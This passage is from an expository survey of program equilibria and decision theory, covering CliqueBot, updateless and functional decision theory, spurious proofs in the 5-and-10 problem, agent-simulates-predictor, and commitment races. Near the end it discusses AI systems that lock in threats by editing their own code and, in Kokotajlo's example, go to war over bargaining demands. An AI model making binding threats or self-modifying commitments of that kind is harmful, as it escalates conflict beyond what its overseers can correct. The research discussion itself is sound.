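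Nigel Howard (1971) had earlier let strategies respond to strategies by arranging them in an infinite hierarchy, with the rules at each level responding to the rules one level below. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy's complexity may explain why it found few applications.

They also enlarge the set of possible agreements by changing who randomizes. Tennenholtz's programs may return a mixture of actions, such as "cooperate with probability ½", but each program's randomness is independent of the other's. That is a handicap in this game:

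| | Other fights | Other relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The best fair arrangement is to toss one coin to decide who fights and who relinquishes, which gives each player an average of 5. Independent programs can't do this. If each fights with probability p, each player averages 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which reaches a maximum of only 3⅛ at p = ⅝.

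Kalai and colleagues have the players randomize before submitting their devices, which then return definite actions. Each player submits a description of the joint lottery they want, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to settle the lottery. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which gives a result of 0.3, and this could mean that player 1 fights. If one player picks a number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly distributed whatever the other picks, so neither can bias it alone. If the descriptions differ, both players take their fallback actions, which they have chosen at random to hold each other to the threat point.

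This makes every individually rational payoff available, including those that need a shared coin, but only because the model limits which devices the players may use. A program that could read the opponent's random number before setting its own would win every toss. For contracts, Kalai and colleagues suggest hiding each player's choice with cryptography. Each player submits a large number, the product of either two or three primes, and later reveals the factors. The result of the toss depends on whether both players used the same number of primes.

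### One extra space

Suppose two programmers both submit CliqueBot, but one adds a comment or an extra space. The texts differ, so both programs return D and both players get 0, the same as if they had submitted "return D". Howard pointed out this problem in the original paper. LaVictoire and colleagues observe that the two published versions would have defected against each other, because McAfee wrote the program as a formula of recursion theory and Howard wrote it in BASIC. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer also call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

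*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* points out that, throughout this family of results, conditioning on a device's identity prevents circularity but also prevents cooperation with a different device that would make the same decisions. This makes the cooperation brittle. A program also can't test in general whether another program behaves like it, because a test that worked for every pair of programs could be used to solve the halting problem.

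Looser tests are also riskier. Howard compares CliqueBot to a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to others with green beards. A mutant with the beard but not the kindness would exploit them. CliqueBot is safe from such mutants because it checks the whole program, and a program with identical code can't behave differently. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutines that play the prisoner's dilemma. The programs could then differ elsewhere, but those subroutines would still have to be identical.

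A program could instead cooperate with any opponent on a list. Suppose Howard rewrote his program to cooperate with McAfee's as well as with its own copies. McAfee's program would still cooperate only with its own copies, so it would defect, and Howard would get −1. McAfee could add Howard's new program to a list of his own, but this would change the text of McAfee's program, so Howard's list would be out of date. The two could solve this by writing their programs together. Howard notes that the self-recognition trick can produce a pair, P and Q, that recognize each other although neither recognizes itself. But then each programmer has to know about the other in advance, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

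The problem has become more practical now that language models can write the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submit Python programs that receive each other's code before playing, and some of these programs parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. A program that does this can accept opponents whose code is worded in different ways, but it has to make sure that none of them will defect.

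### Why defection remains an equilibrium

Letting programs read each other's source code adds equilibria, but mutual defection remains one. If both players submit "return D", neither can gain by switching, because changing one program does not affect what the other returns. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the two programs that always return those actions are a program equilibrium.

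It also adds a great many of them. Take two versions of CliqueBot that differ by one space:

| | Other submits version 1 | Other submits version 2 | Other submits "return D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Version 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **"Return D"** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The three cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right are all equilibria, and each additional wording of the program would add another equilibrium. A player who wants to cooperate has reason to prefer version 1 to version 2 only if they expect the other player to submit it. So although Tennenholtz's theorem proves that cooperation is possible, it doesn't imply that rational players will cooperate.

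Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but fairly likely to if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. The same goes for CliqueBot. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is worthless because each player gains by breaking it, but players who promise to submit a particular text have reason to do so if they expect the other player to do the same. Text comparison thus turns the dilemma into a coordination problem that a short conversation can solve.

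### Running the opponent instead

Programmers who don't know each other would do better with a program that ignores the wording of the opponent's code and responds to its behavior. The obvious candidate is the simple copier, which runs the opponent's program with the copier's source code as input and returns the result. It cooperates with "return C", however it is formatted, and defects against "return D". CliqueBot defects against the copier, so the copier defects too. Whenever the copier halts, it matches its opponent's action, so no opponent can exploit it.

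But two copiers, A and B, never halt against each other, because each runs the other and waits for it to finish. If A halted after n steps, those steps would include a complete run of B, which would take fewer than n steps. That run would include a complete run of A on the same input, which would take fewer steps still. This is a contradiction, because the same program always takes the same number of steps on the same input.

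Howard noticed this regress and proposed requiring every program in the tournament to answer within a fixed time. If each copier simulates its opponent for at most N steps and returns D when they run out, both return D and get 0, even though each would have cooperated with any cooperator. A's simulation of B can't finish within N steps, because the simulated B would first have to spend N steps simulating A.

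## Agents that choose by searching for proofs, from 2009

Two copiers with a time limit both defect because each tries to find out what the other does before acting. But if they run the same algorithm, one can't return C while the other returns D. An agent that took this into account would choose between (C, C) and (D, D). Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) turned this idea into a general theory of choice.

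### Choosing an output wherever it is computed

Dai considers a decision algorithm S that has its own source code and an input X, which contains all its memories and sense data. If S returns Y on input X, every program that runs S on X receives Y. The choice also affects programs that instead run a different algorithm that always gives the same output. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program with S running inside it. S should work out how each program it cares about would run for every output it might return, then return the output with the highest expected utility.

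In Newcomb's problem, the predictor computes S to decide how to fill the boxes, and the player computes S to choose. Both computations give the same output, so S compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

The theory also changes how an agent treats its observations. In counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads and considers only what it can still gain will refuse to pay. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100, and S evaluates each output by what the agent would end up with after heads and after tails. If the predictor is always right, paying leaves the agent with either $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100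 either way, so S pays.

According to *Timeline of decision theory*, this became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), a name that Dai's post did not yet use. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes a version in which the agent picks a policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation.

Dai left a large gap in the theory. To compare outputs, S has to know what would follow from each, and Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that could estimate this.

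### Proofs about one's own action

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, filled the gap with a search for proofs. A program called the world returns a utility, and somewhere in its calculation it calls a second program, the agent. The agent can read the source code of both. Here is Newcomb's problem in this form:

```
World:
    box 1 holds 1,000
    box 2 holds 1,000,000 if agent() = 1, otherwise 0
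    if agent() = 1, return box 2
    otherwise, return box 1 + box 2
```

The agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "if I return a, the utility is u". It then returns the action for which it has proved the highest utility. Here it soon proves that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and returning 2 yields 1,000. Neither proof requires knowing how the agent works, because the world's code calls the same function to fill the boxes and to pay out.

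The world takes no input and the agent is deterministic, so the utility is a fixed number and only one action will occur. Any sentence of the form "if the agent takes the other action, the utility is u" has a false premise, so it is true for every value of u. Slepnev's agent has to avoid finding proofs of such sentences before it chooses.

Slepnev argues that an agent avoids spurious proofs if it searches long enough. Suppose the agent can take either 5 or 10 dollars, and it proves in Peano arithmetic (PA) that taking the 10 yields 0. It also proves the intended sentence, that taking the 10 yields 10. Together these imply that it does not take the 10, and from that it can quickly prove that taking the 10 yields a million. The agent would then take the 10, so PA would have proved a falsehood. This can't happen if PA proves only truths, so the agent never proves that taking the 10 yields 0.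 PA can prove that the agent rejects the 5 by tracing the agent's whole run, but that proof is longer than any the agent examines.

This argument works only if the length limit is high enough to allow the intended proofs and the step that combines them with any misleading ones. The world's code is not enough to determine how high the limit must be. An agent that instead stops at the first proof it finds for each action does not have this protection.

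### How an agent proves that 5 is better than 10

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives a simple agent that fails:

```
Agent:
    search for a proof that taking 5 yields more than taking 10
    if the search succeeds, take 5
    otherwise, take 10
```

This looks safe, since taking 5 does not yield more than taking 10. But let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0", and assume for simplicity that the search covers every proof in PA.

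1. Suppose P has a proof. Then the search succeeds and the agent takes 5.
2. The world pays 5 for this, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take 10. The second half of P therefore has a false premise, which makes it true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. PA can establish this from the source code, which means that PA ⊢ □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.

The search therefore succeeds, and the agent takes the 5. The proof is spurious. Every step is valid and P is true, but "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is true only because the agent does not take the 10. The agent's rule amounts to "if I can prove that I will take the 5, I will take it", which follows the same pattern as the opening example of Löb's theorem, a program that returns C if it proves that it returns C.

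*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to step 1. If the agent acts only on proofs that favor the 5, its designer has rigged it. If it acts on whichever comparison it proves first, a proof of P isn't enough to make it take the 5, because it might already have found a proof that the 10 is better. PA would have to prove that this doesn't happen, and in general it can't. One reply to the post grants that a designer usually has to alter an algorithm to make it fail this way, but treats the 5-and-10 problem as a test of what an agent assumes about its own reasoning when it considers an action it won't take.

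### Which search orders go wrong

Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly when the failure occurs for one class of agents that are not rigged in the way the objection describes. Such an agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent uses the oracle to go through the possible utilities in a fixed order, which it knows, and records the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility.

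For each action, the agent records either the true utility or the first utility on its list. The true utility always has a proof, so the agent records a false one only if it comes earlier on the list and also has a proof. PA then proves two different utilities for the same action, and therefore proves that the agent does not take it. Every utility for that action then has a proof, so the agent records the first on its list.

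Suppose the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent breaks ties in favor of the 10. Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives these choices:

| First utility tried for taking 5 | Tries 0 first for taking 10 | Tries 5 first for taking 10 | Tries 10 first for taking 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | takes 10 | takes 10 | takes 10 |
| **5** | takes 5 | takes 10 | takes 10 |
| **10** | takes 5 | takes 10 | takes 10 |

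The agent takes the 5 exactly when the first utility it tries for the 10 is lower than both 5 and the first utility it tries for the 5. Suppose it tries 0 first for the 10 and 5 first for the 5. If PA proves that the agent does not take the 10, the agent records 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, so it does not take the 10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take the 10. If the agent instead tries 0 first for both actions, the argument fails because PA cannot rule out that the agent records 0 for both and breaks the tie in favor of the 10.

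So the objection is right that the derivation does not apply to every agent that searches for proofs. But an agent with no built-in preference for the 5 can still fail, just because it starts with a low guess for one action and a higher guess for the other.

### A misleading proof from another program

A second program can also supply the spurious proof. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012), action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent receives a proof as input. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it solves the problem on its own.

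A program Q supplies the proof. Let X be the sentence "if the agent, given Q's proof, takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it does anything else, it gets at most 5". Q searches through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, then gives it to the agent. If X has a proof, Q finds it, the agent checks it and takes action 1, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

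Nothing in this agent favors the 5, and it rejects every invalid argument, but Q could have used the same method to steer it to any other action. In a game between programs that read each other's code, an opponent could include Q in its own code. An agent that first checks the proofs its opponent suggests would then take the action its opponent steered it to.

Slepnev notes that the same thing can happen by accident. If the world performs a long calculation before paying out the 10, the intended proof has to include the steps of that calculation. The spurious proof can leave them out, so it may be much shorter. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs could therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action.

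Agents that don't compare actions avoid the problem. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, considers an agent that takes any action it can prove will meet a fixed target, such as a utility of at least 7. It relies only on a theorem about the action it takes, so the theorem's premise is true. But it has no reason to look for an action that exceeds the target. Fallenstein also considers an agent with a fallback action, which it abandons only for an action it proves to be better. This agent can take the 5 even if its fallback is to take the 10, because it has to prove something about the fallback, which it then doesn't take.

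### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's remedy, the chicken rule, is to take immediately any action that one proves one will not take. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built the rule into an agent that consults an oracle:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action a, take a.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "if the agent takes a, the utility is u". If some action has no such u, give up.
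3. Take the action with the highest utility found.

If PA proves only truths, the agent never acts on step 1, because doing so would make PA's theorem false. So PA never proves that the agent will not take a particular action. It also can't prove two different utilities for the same action, since together they would imply that the agent does not take it. In Newcomb's problem, PA can prove from the world's code that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking two yields 1,000. These are the only utilities PA proves, so the agent takes one box. The same reasoning gives 10 in the 5-and-10 problem and cooperation between two identical agents in the prisoner's dilemma. This argument has to be made outside PA, because PA, if consistent, never proves that a sentence has no proof.

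The rule works by keeping the agent's choice unpredictable in PA until the agent makes it. Benson-Tilsen describes this as sabotaging one's own self-knowledge, and notes that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule. Benson-Tilsen also proved that if an agent knows its search order, but otherwise knows only its actions and the possible utilities, the only search order that guarantees the best result in every world is to try the highest possible utility first for every action. This order has the same effect as the chicken rule, because if PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would record the highest utility for that action and end up choosing an action PA had ruled out.

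No real computer has a halting oracle, so *A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev, 2012) approximates the rule without one. The agent searches until it has found at least one proof for each action, the longest of which has length L. It then checks every proof shorter than 10^L for a proof that it will not take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. If not, it takes the best action from its original search. Suppose the original search found a spurious proof that taking the 10 yields 0. The intended proof that it yields 10 is shorter than 10^L, and so is the proof, which follows from these two, that the agent does not take the 10. The agent would then take the 10 and make a theorem of PA false, so the original search cannot have found the spurious proof. The method can still fail if a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the intended one.

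Slepnev's oracle agent also gives up whenever there is an action for which PA proves no utility. In the discussion of the halting-oracle post, he expects this to happen in many games where the players differ. He calls the problem trivial when the programs and payoffs are identical, moderately difficult when the programs differ, and very difficult when the payoffs differ.

The chicken rule also deals only with proofs. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number when, and only when, it is about to choose it, so a brain scan could show its choice in advance. Such evidence makes an action improbable without proving that the agent won't take it. The obvious extension is to take any action with probability 0, but Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the probability to an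 infinitesimal.

### Trusting the shorter proof

Another idea is to accept spurious proofs as valid but rank them below better ones. The intended proof that taking the 10 yields 10 uses only one line of the world's code, whereas a spurious proof relies on reasoning about the agent's own behavior. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if "φ implies ψ" has a short proof, and every proof of "φ implies not ψ" is much longer, then ψ is what would really follow if φ were true. He left the conjecture informal because nobody had an exact definition of "what would really follow".

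*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes it with this pair of programs:

```
World:
    if the agent takes action 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0
    otherwise, return 5

Agent:
    if PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the utility is 10", take action 1
    otherwise, take action 2
```

PA is consistent, so action 1 should yield 10. But PA proves that it yields 0. To see why, let T be PA plus the assumptions that the agent takes action 1 and that the utility is not 0.

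1. In T, PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would have yielded 0.
2. In T, the agent took action 1, so its search must have succeeded. PA therefore proves that action 1 yields 10.
3. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1, and hence that the utility is 10.
4. Since PA is consistent and proves both of T's added assumptions, it cannot refute them. So T is consistent.
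5. T has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is inconsistent.

Its two assumptions therefore contradict each other in PA, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, the utility is 0". PA does not prove that the utility would be anything other than 0, because it cannot rule out its own inconsistency, and if PA were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Garrabrant's test thus selects 0 as the real consequence of action 1. The agent actually takes action 2 and gets 5, but the test also implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1.

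The post traces the mistake to step 2, an inference backward from the action to the proof search that caused it. The inference is logically valid, but someone who asks what would happen if the agent acted differently is asking about the action's effects, with its causes held fixed. The Troll Bridge problem, which researchers later posed for agents that use probabilities, depends on the same backward step.

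The conjecture still fails if the agent's search is limited. If the agent examines proofs up to length n, the length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10, using a step-by-step trace of the agent's computation that shows it takes action 2, but this proof must be longer than n. Otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

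*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture, based on a measure of distance between statements, but an update to the post reports a counterexample to that version too. *Counterfactual Induction* instead defined the consequences of impossible statements directly by proof length, which required a more general notion than a probability distribution. This definition gives definite answers, but the counterexamples are a reason to doubt that short proofs lead to the right ones.

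### Imagining a copy that acts differently

Agents could avoid Löb's theorem altogether by reasoning about other agents. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that for each available action, the agent should imagine a copy of itself that differs only in taking that action in the present decision. The agent then does what the most successful copy does. The copy that takes the 10 gets 10, whatever the original agent does.

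One reply is that this amounts to causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by changing the action and its physical effects while leaving everything else as it is. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin, the agent compares a version of itself that returns C with one that returns D, while the twin runs the original program in both cases. By the usual dominance argument, the version that returns D does better, so the agent and its twin both defect, and each does worse than if both had cooperated.

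The agent could replace the twin too, but then it has to recognize every program in the world that computes the same thing as it does. In the discussion of the post on proof limits, Slepnev describes a world with one exact copy of the agent and another program whose code is slightly different but equivalent. If the agent replaces only the exact copy, it defects against the equivalent program. Slepnev's agents can treat both alike if they can prove that the two programs give the same output, but proving facts about their own output exposes them to spurious proofs.

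### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, presented Dai's idea as a theory for philosophers. Instead of asking what would happen if it performed some act, the agent asks what would happen if its decision algorithm had some output. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives this formula for the policy the agent follows:

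best policy = the π that maximizes Σ P("Q = π" ▷ o) × U(o)

Here Q is the agent's algorithm, π is a policy that Q might output, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P("Q = π" ▷ o) is the probability that o would result if Q output π. As in Dai's theory, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

The formula leaves ▷ undefined. Q is a fixed algorithm with only one output, so for every other π the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. The theory therefore needs logical counterfactuals. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another presentation of the theory, acknowledges this and adds that the theory needs a way to tell when two algorithms are similar.

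In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein tried to define these counterfactuals with causal diagrams and with proof search. In the diagrams, the algorithm's output is a single node with arrows to everything that depends on it, and the agent changes that node. According to Arbital, nobody has a general method for drawing such diagrams, and the proof-based approach only sometimes captures the intended meaning. Arbital also says that functional decision theory is no less precise than causal decision theory as philosophers usually present it, because they often take causal counterfactuals for granted too.

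The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that there is no good model of supposing the impossible. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If functional decision theory works the same way, it implies that the opaque box would be empty and also contain a million dollars if Q recommended taking both boxes. The 5-and-10 problem is a formal case of this objection.

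The agent could instead refuse to draw some of the consequences, but Schwarz thinks this would make its probabilities incoherent, because it would be certain of both the axioms of arithmetic and a supposition that they refute. He also asks whether the algorithm's answers to other problems would have stayed the same if it had given a different answer to one problem. If they would have changed, the agent might choose an act in one situation because of its advantages in another.

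Schwarz also rejects some of the theory's advice. Suppose a blackmailer who predicts people very reliably, but not perfectly, demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that someone who is already being blackmailed can't choose not to be, and should pay. He admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

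In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He values existing, even miserably, so the theory tells him to have children. One commenter replied that if the predictions are perfect, the cases where the theory does worse are impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictions. He accepts that selfish people who follow the theory often do better on average than those who follow causal decision theory, but doesn't think this is the right test of rationality.

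Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with an ordinary one, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* is similar in that the reasoner sets aside some of what it knows about the agent, so that several agents with different choices remain possible. No contradiction then arises, but the reasoner has to decide how much to set aside. It must set aside enough to leave more than one choice possible, but not so much that it can no longer tell which other programs compute the same output as the agent.

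## When one program can out-compute the other, from 2010

An agent that chooses by proof has to establish how the rest of the world depends on its action. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem this was easy, because the world's code filled the opaque box by running the agent. A predictor with less computing power than the agent can't run it, and has to rely on general reasoning about how the agent decides. The agent can run the predictor and find out what is in the box before choosing, but this ability leaves it with $999,000 less.

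Gary Drescher proposed the "agent simulates predictor" problem in April 2010. Slepnev published it in *Example decision theory problem* (2011), where Drescher credited Dai and others with earlier versions based on the prisoner's dilemma.

### A short search against a long one

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version. The predictor reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger than PA and prove that PA's theorems are true. The agent reasons in PA but searches much further. Here is the pair with a limit on each search:

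```
Predictor:
    search ZFC proofs of up to N symbols for a proof of what the agent does
    if the first such proof shows that it takes one box, put 1,000,000 in the opaque box
    otherwise, leave the opaque box empty

Agent:
    for each payoff, in the order 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000, 0:
        search PA proofs of up to M symbols for a proof that some action yields it
        if the search succeeds, take that action
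    if every search fails, take both boxes
```

If N is a million and M is 10^10,000,000, a PA proof within the agent's limit can trace every step of the predictor's search.

1. If the agent acts on a proof of "if I take this action, I get u", it really gets u, because the premise is true and PA proves only truths.
2. Suppose the predictor has filled the opaque box. By tracing the predictor's search, PA proves that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000. The agent finds this proof and takes both.
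3. Suppose the predictor has left the box empty. Neither action would then yield 1,001,000 or 1,000,000, so by step 1 the agent finds no proof that either does. It does find a proof that taking both boxes yields 1,000, and takes both.
4. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. This argument doesn't need to trace either search, so it is short when written out in ZFC. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

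The agent gets $1,000. The one-line program "take one box" would have got $1,000,000, because the predictor could have read its action from its code.

The agent tries the highest payoff first for every action, the search order that protects against spurious proofs in the 5-and-10 problem. Neither this order nor the chicken rule helps here, because the agent proves only what is in the box, not which action it will take. From the box's contents it correctly concludes that taking one box yields nothing, but the predictor would have filled the box if the agent had been one that takes one box.

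The result changes if the two exchange methods:

| Predictor's search | Agent's search | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, short | PA, long | both boxes | $1,000 |
| PA, long | ZFC, short | one box | $1,000,000 |

In the second row, the agent can't trace the predictor's run, but it can prove that the prediction will be right. The predictor searches far enough to determine what the agent does, and ZFC proves that every theorem of PA is true. The agent therefore proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and stops searching.

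One commenter on Slepnev's post objected that the weak predictor's stronger axioms give it an unfair advantage. But the agent and the predictor can't both have this advantage, because two theories that each prove the other consistent are both inconsistent. Another objection is that a prediction the agent can calculate in advance doesn't depend on its choice, so the agent is right to treat the box as empty. But the predictor left the box empty because of how this agent makes decisions, and would have filled it for a different agent.

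### Deciding before the predictor gives up

The agent could avoid the problem by choosing quickly and leaving most of its computing power unused. In a related problem, the predictor runs the agent for N steps and, if it hasn't finished by then, predicts that it will take both boxes. An agent can do well here by treating its running time as part of its choice. It searches for proofs of the form "if I return this action within N steps, the payoff is u", and returns "one box" within that limit.

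This fails for some values of N. Suppose N is a random number with 100 binary digits. A proof about the predictor has to contain N, so it is more than 100 digits long, and searching every text of that length takes more than 2^100 steps. That is more than N, so the agent finds the proof too late. If N is enormous but has a short definition, such as a tower of powers of 10, the agent can finish in time.

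### Demanding nine dollars out of ten

A weaker player can also use a stronger one's predictive power against it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game between a person and an updateless agent that can simulate the person completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote down in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

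The person can't simulate the agent, but knows it is a powerful predictor and expects it to foresee a demand of 9 and settle for 1. So the person writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would get it nothing.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the total to $3. If each player demands either $1 or $2, the payoffs are:

| | Other demands 1 | Other demands 2 |
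|---|---|---|
| **Demand 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Demand 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

As commenters there pointed out, this is closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but both do worst if neither does. Here, too, the best reply to a high demand is a low one.

The stronger player's predictions don't have to be perfect. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability p and always makes the best reply to its prediction. Demanding 2 then gets the weaker player 2p on average, because a wrong prediction leads both players to demand 2 and get nothing. Demanding 1 always gets it 1, so the weaker player should demand 2 whenever p is more than ½.

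One commenter observed that a rock resting on the accelerator would win at Chicken against any intelligent driver. The rock wins because nothing the other driver does can affect it. The person who writes 9 has the same advantage, because the agent treats that demand as fixed and adapts to it.

### Racing to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalizes this to agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how their situation arose. Such an agent makes threats if it expects others to give in, and gives in to credible threats itself. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. In the game of Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins.

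"First" here refers to the order of steps in an agent's reasoning, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the other by reasoning, and yields to any commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. An agent built this year could lose to one built next year if the earlier agent predicts what the later one will do before committing, and the later agent commits without considering the earlier one.

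If both commit without knowing about each other's commitments, both may demand $9 and get nothing. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, and each decides to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. They use different formulas for a fair bargain, so when they meet years later, each treats what the other considers a fair demand as bullying, and they go to war.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee this in time to choose better commitments. They would all benefit from thinking for longer, but each has a reason to commit sooner than the others, and so may commit before it understands the danger. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, but thinks programs are more exposed to it than people because programs can make a commitment binding by editing their own code.

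One proposed remedy is a mandatory delay before commitments take effect, during which agents can see each other's commitments and withdraw their own. But the delay may simply start a new race over who decides first whether to withdraw, and someone has to enforce it.

### Choosing a policy before calculating

The agents in these examples lose because they respond to what they have calculated about the other player. Updateless agents avoid a similar problem with observations by choosing a policy in advance.

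Soares and Fallenstein call this policy selection. It is the reason such an agent refuses to pay a blackmailer who can predict it.

The same method can apply to calculations if the agent treats their results like observations. Abram Demski set out this extension in "Policy Selection Solves Most Problems", one of the posts that LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page collects. The agent calculates for a short time, then fixes a policy for responding to everything it calculates later. In agent simulates predictor, there are four policies:

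| If it calculates that the box is full | If it calculates that the box is empty | What the predictor does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes one box | takes one box | fills the box | $1,000,000 |
| takes both | takes both | leaves it empty | $1,000 |
| takes one box | takes both | either, and is right | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| takes both | takes one box | finds no proof and leaves it empty | $0 |

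The third policy copies the prediction, so it has two consistent solutions, while the fourth opposes the prediction and has none. An agent with the first policy is certain to get the million if it adopts the policy early enough for the predictor to prove that it has. The agent may still run the predictor afterwards, but it takes one box whatever the result.

Demski calls the order of such steps logical time. One calculation comes before another in logical time if the second can take the first one's result into account. The weak predictor comes before the strong agent because the agent can compute the prediction and respond to it. If the agent fixes its policy after only a short calculation, it moves ahead of the predictor, which can then respond to the policy.

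In the bargaining game, an agent could adopt a policy of agreeing to an even split. If the other player demands $9, the agent would accept with a probability slightly below 5/9 and otherwise demand $5. Demanding $9 would then earn a person slightly less than $5 on average, so someone who knows about the policy does better by demanding $5. If the person doesn't know about it and demands $9, both players get nothing almost half the time.

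### How early, and with what beliefs

The agent has to calculate for some time before it chooses a policy, but nobody has a general rule for how long. An agent that stops too soon may not yet know that the predictor responds to its policy. If it calculates for too long, it already knows the predictor's output, and taking both boxes looks best.

Bargaining makes this harder, because each player benefits from fixing its policy before the other does. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a whole set of commitments at once, and counts it among the most dangerous commitment races. The proposed solution to the agent-simulates-predictor problem therefore gives agents another reason to act before thinking things through.

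The agent also needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or disproved. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for the $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent the $10,000 provided that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. If q is the agent's initial probability that the digit is odd, a policy of paying gains 10,000q − 100(1 − q) on average, which is positive when q is more than 1/101. An agent that starts with q = ½ therefore pays, even after calculating that the digit is even.

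The predictor could also replace the digit with the sum 2 + 2. Few people would then want the agent to pay $100 because it might have received $10,000 if 2 + 2 were odd. Yet an agent that chose its policy before doing any arithmetic might give that possibility a probability above 1/101, and it would pay. An updateless agent never corrects its starting beliefs when it chooses a policy, so poor ones can harm it permanently.

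The probability axioms can't supply these beliefs, since they give probability 1 to every logical truth. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) listed the choice of a prior over logical statements as an open problem. Hutter and colleagues had defined such a prior with desirable properties in 2013, but Sawin and Demski showed that year that no program can approximate it. Logical inductors, introduced in 2016, give computable probabilities, but these change as the inductor runs, so the agent still has to decide which stage of the calculation to use.

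### Renegotiating after a clash

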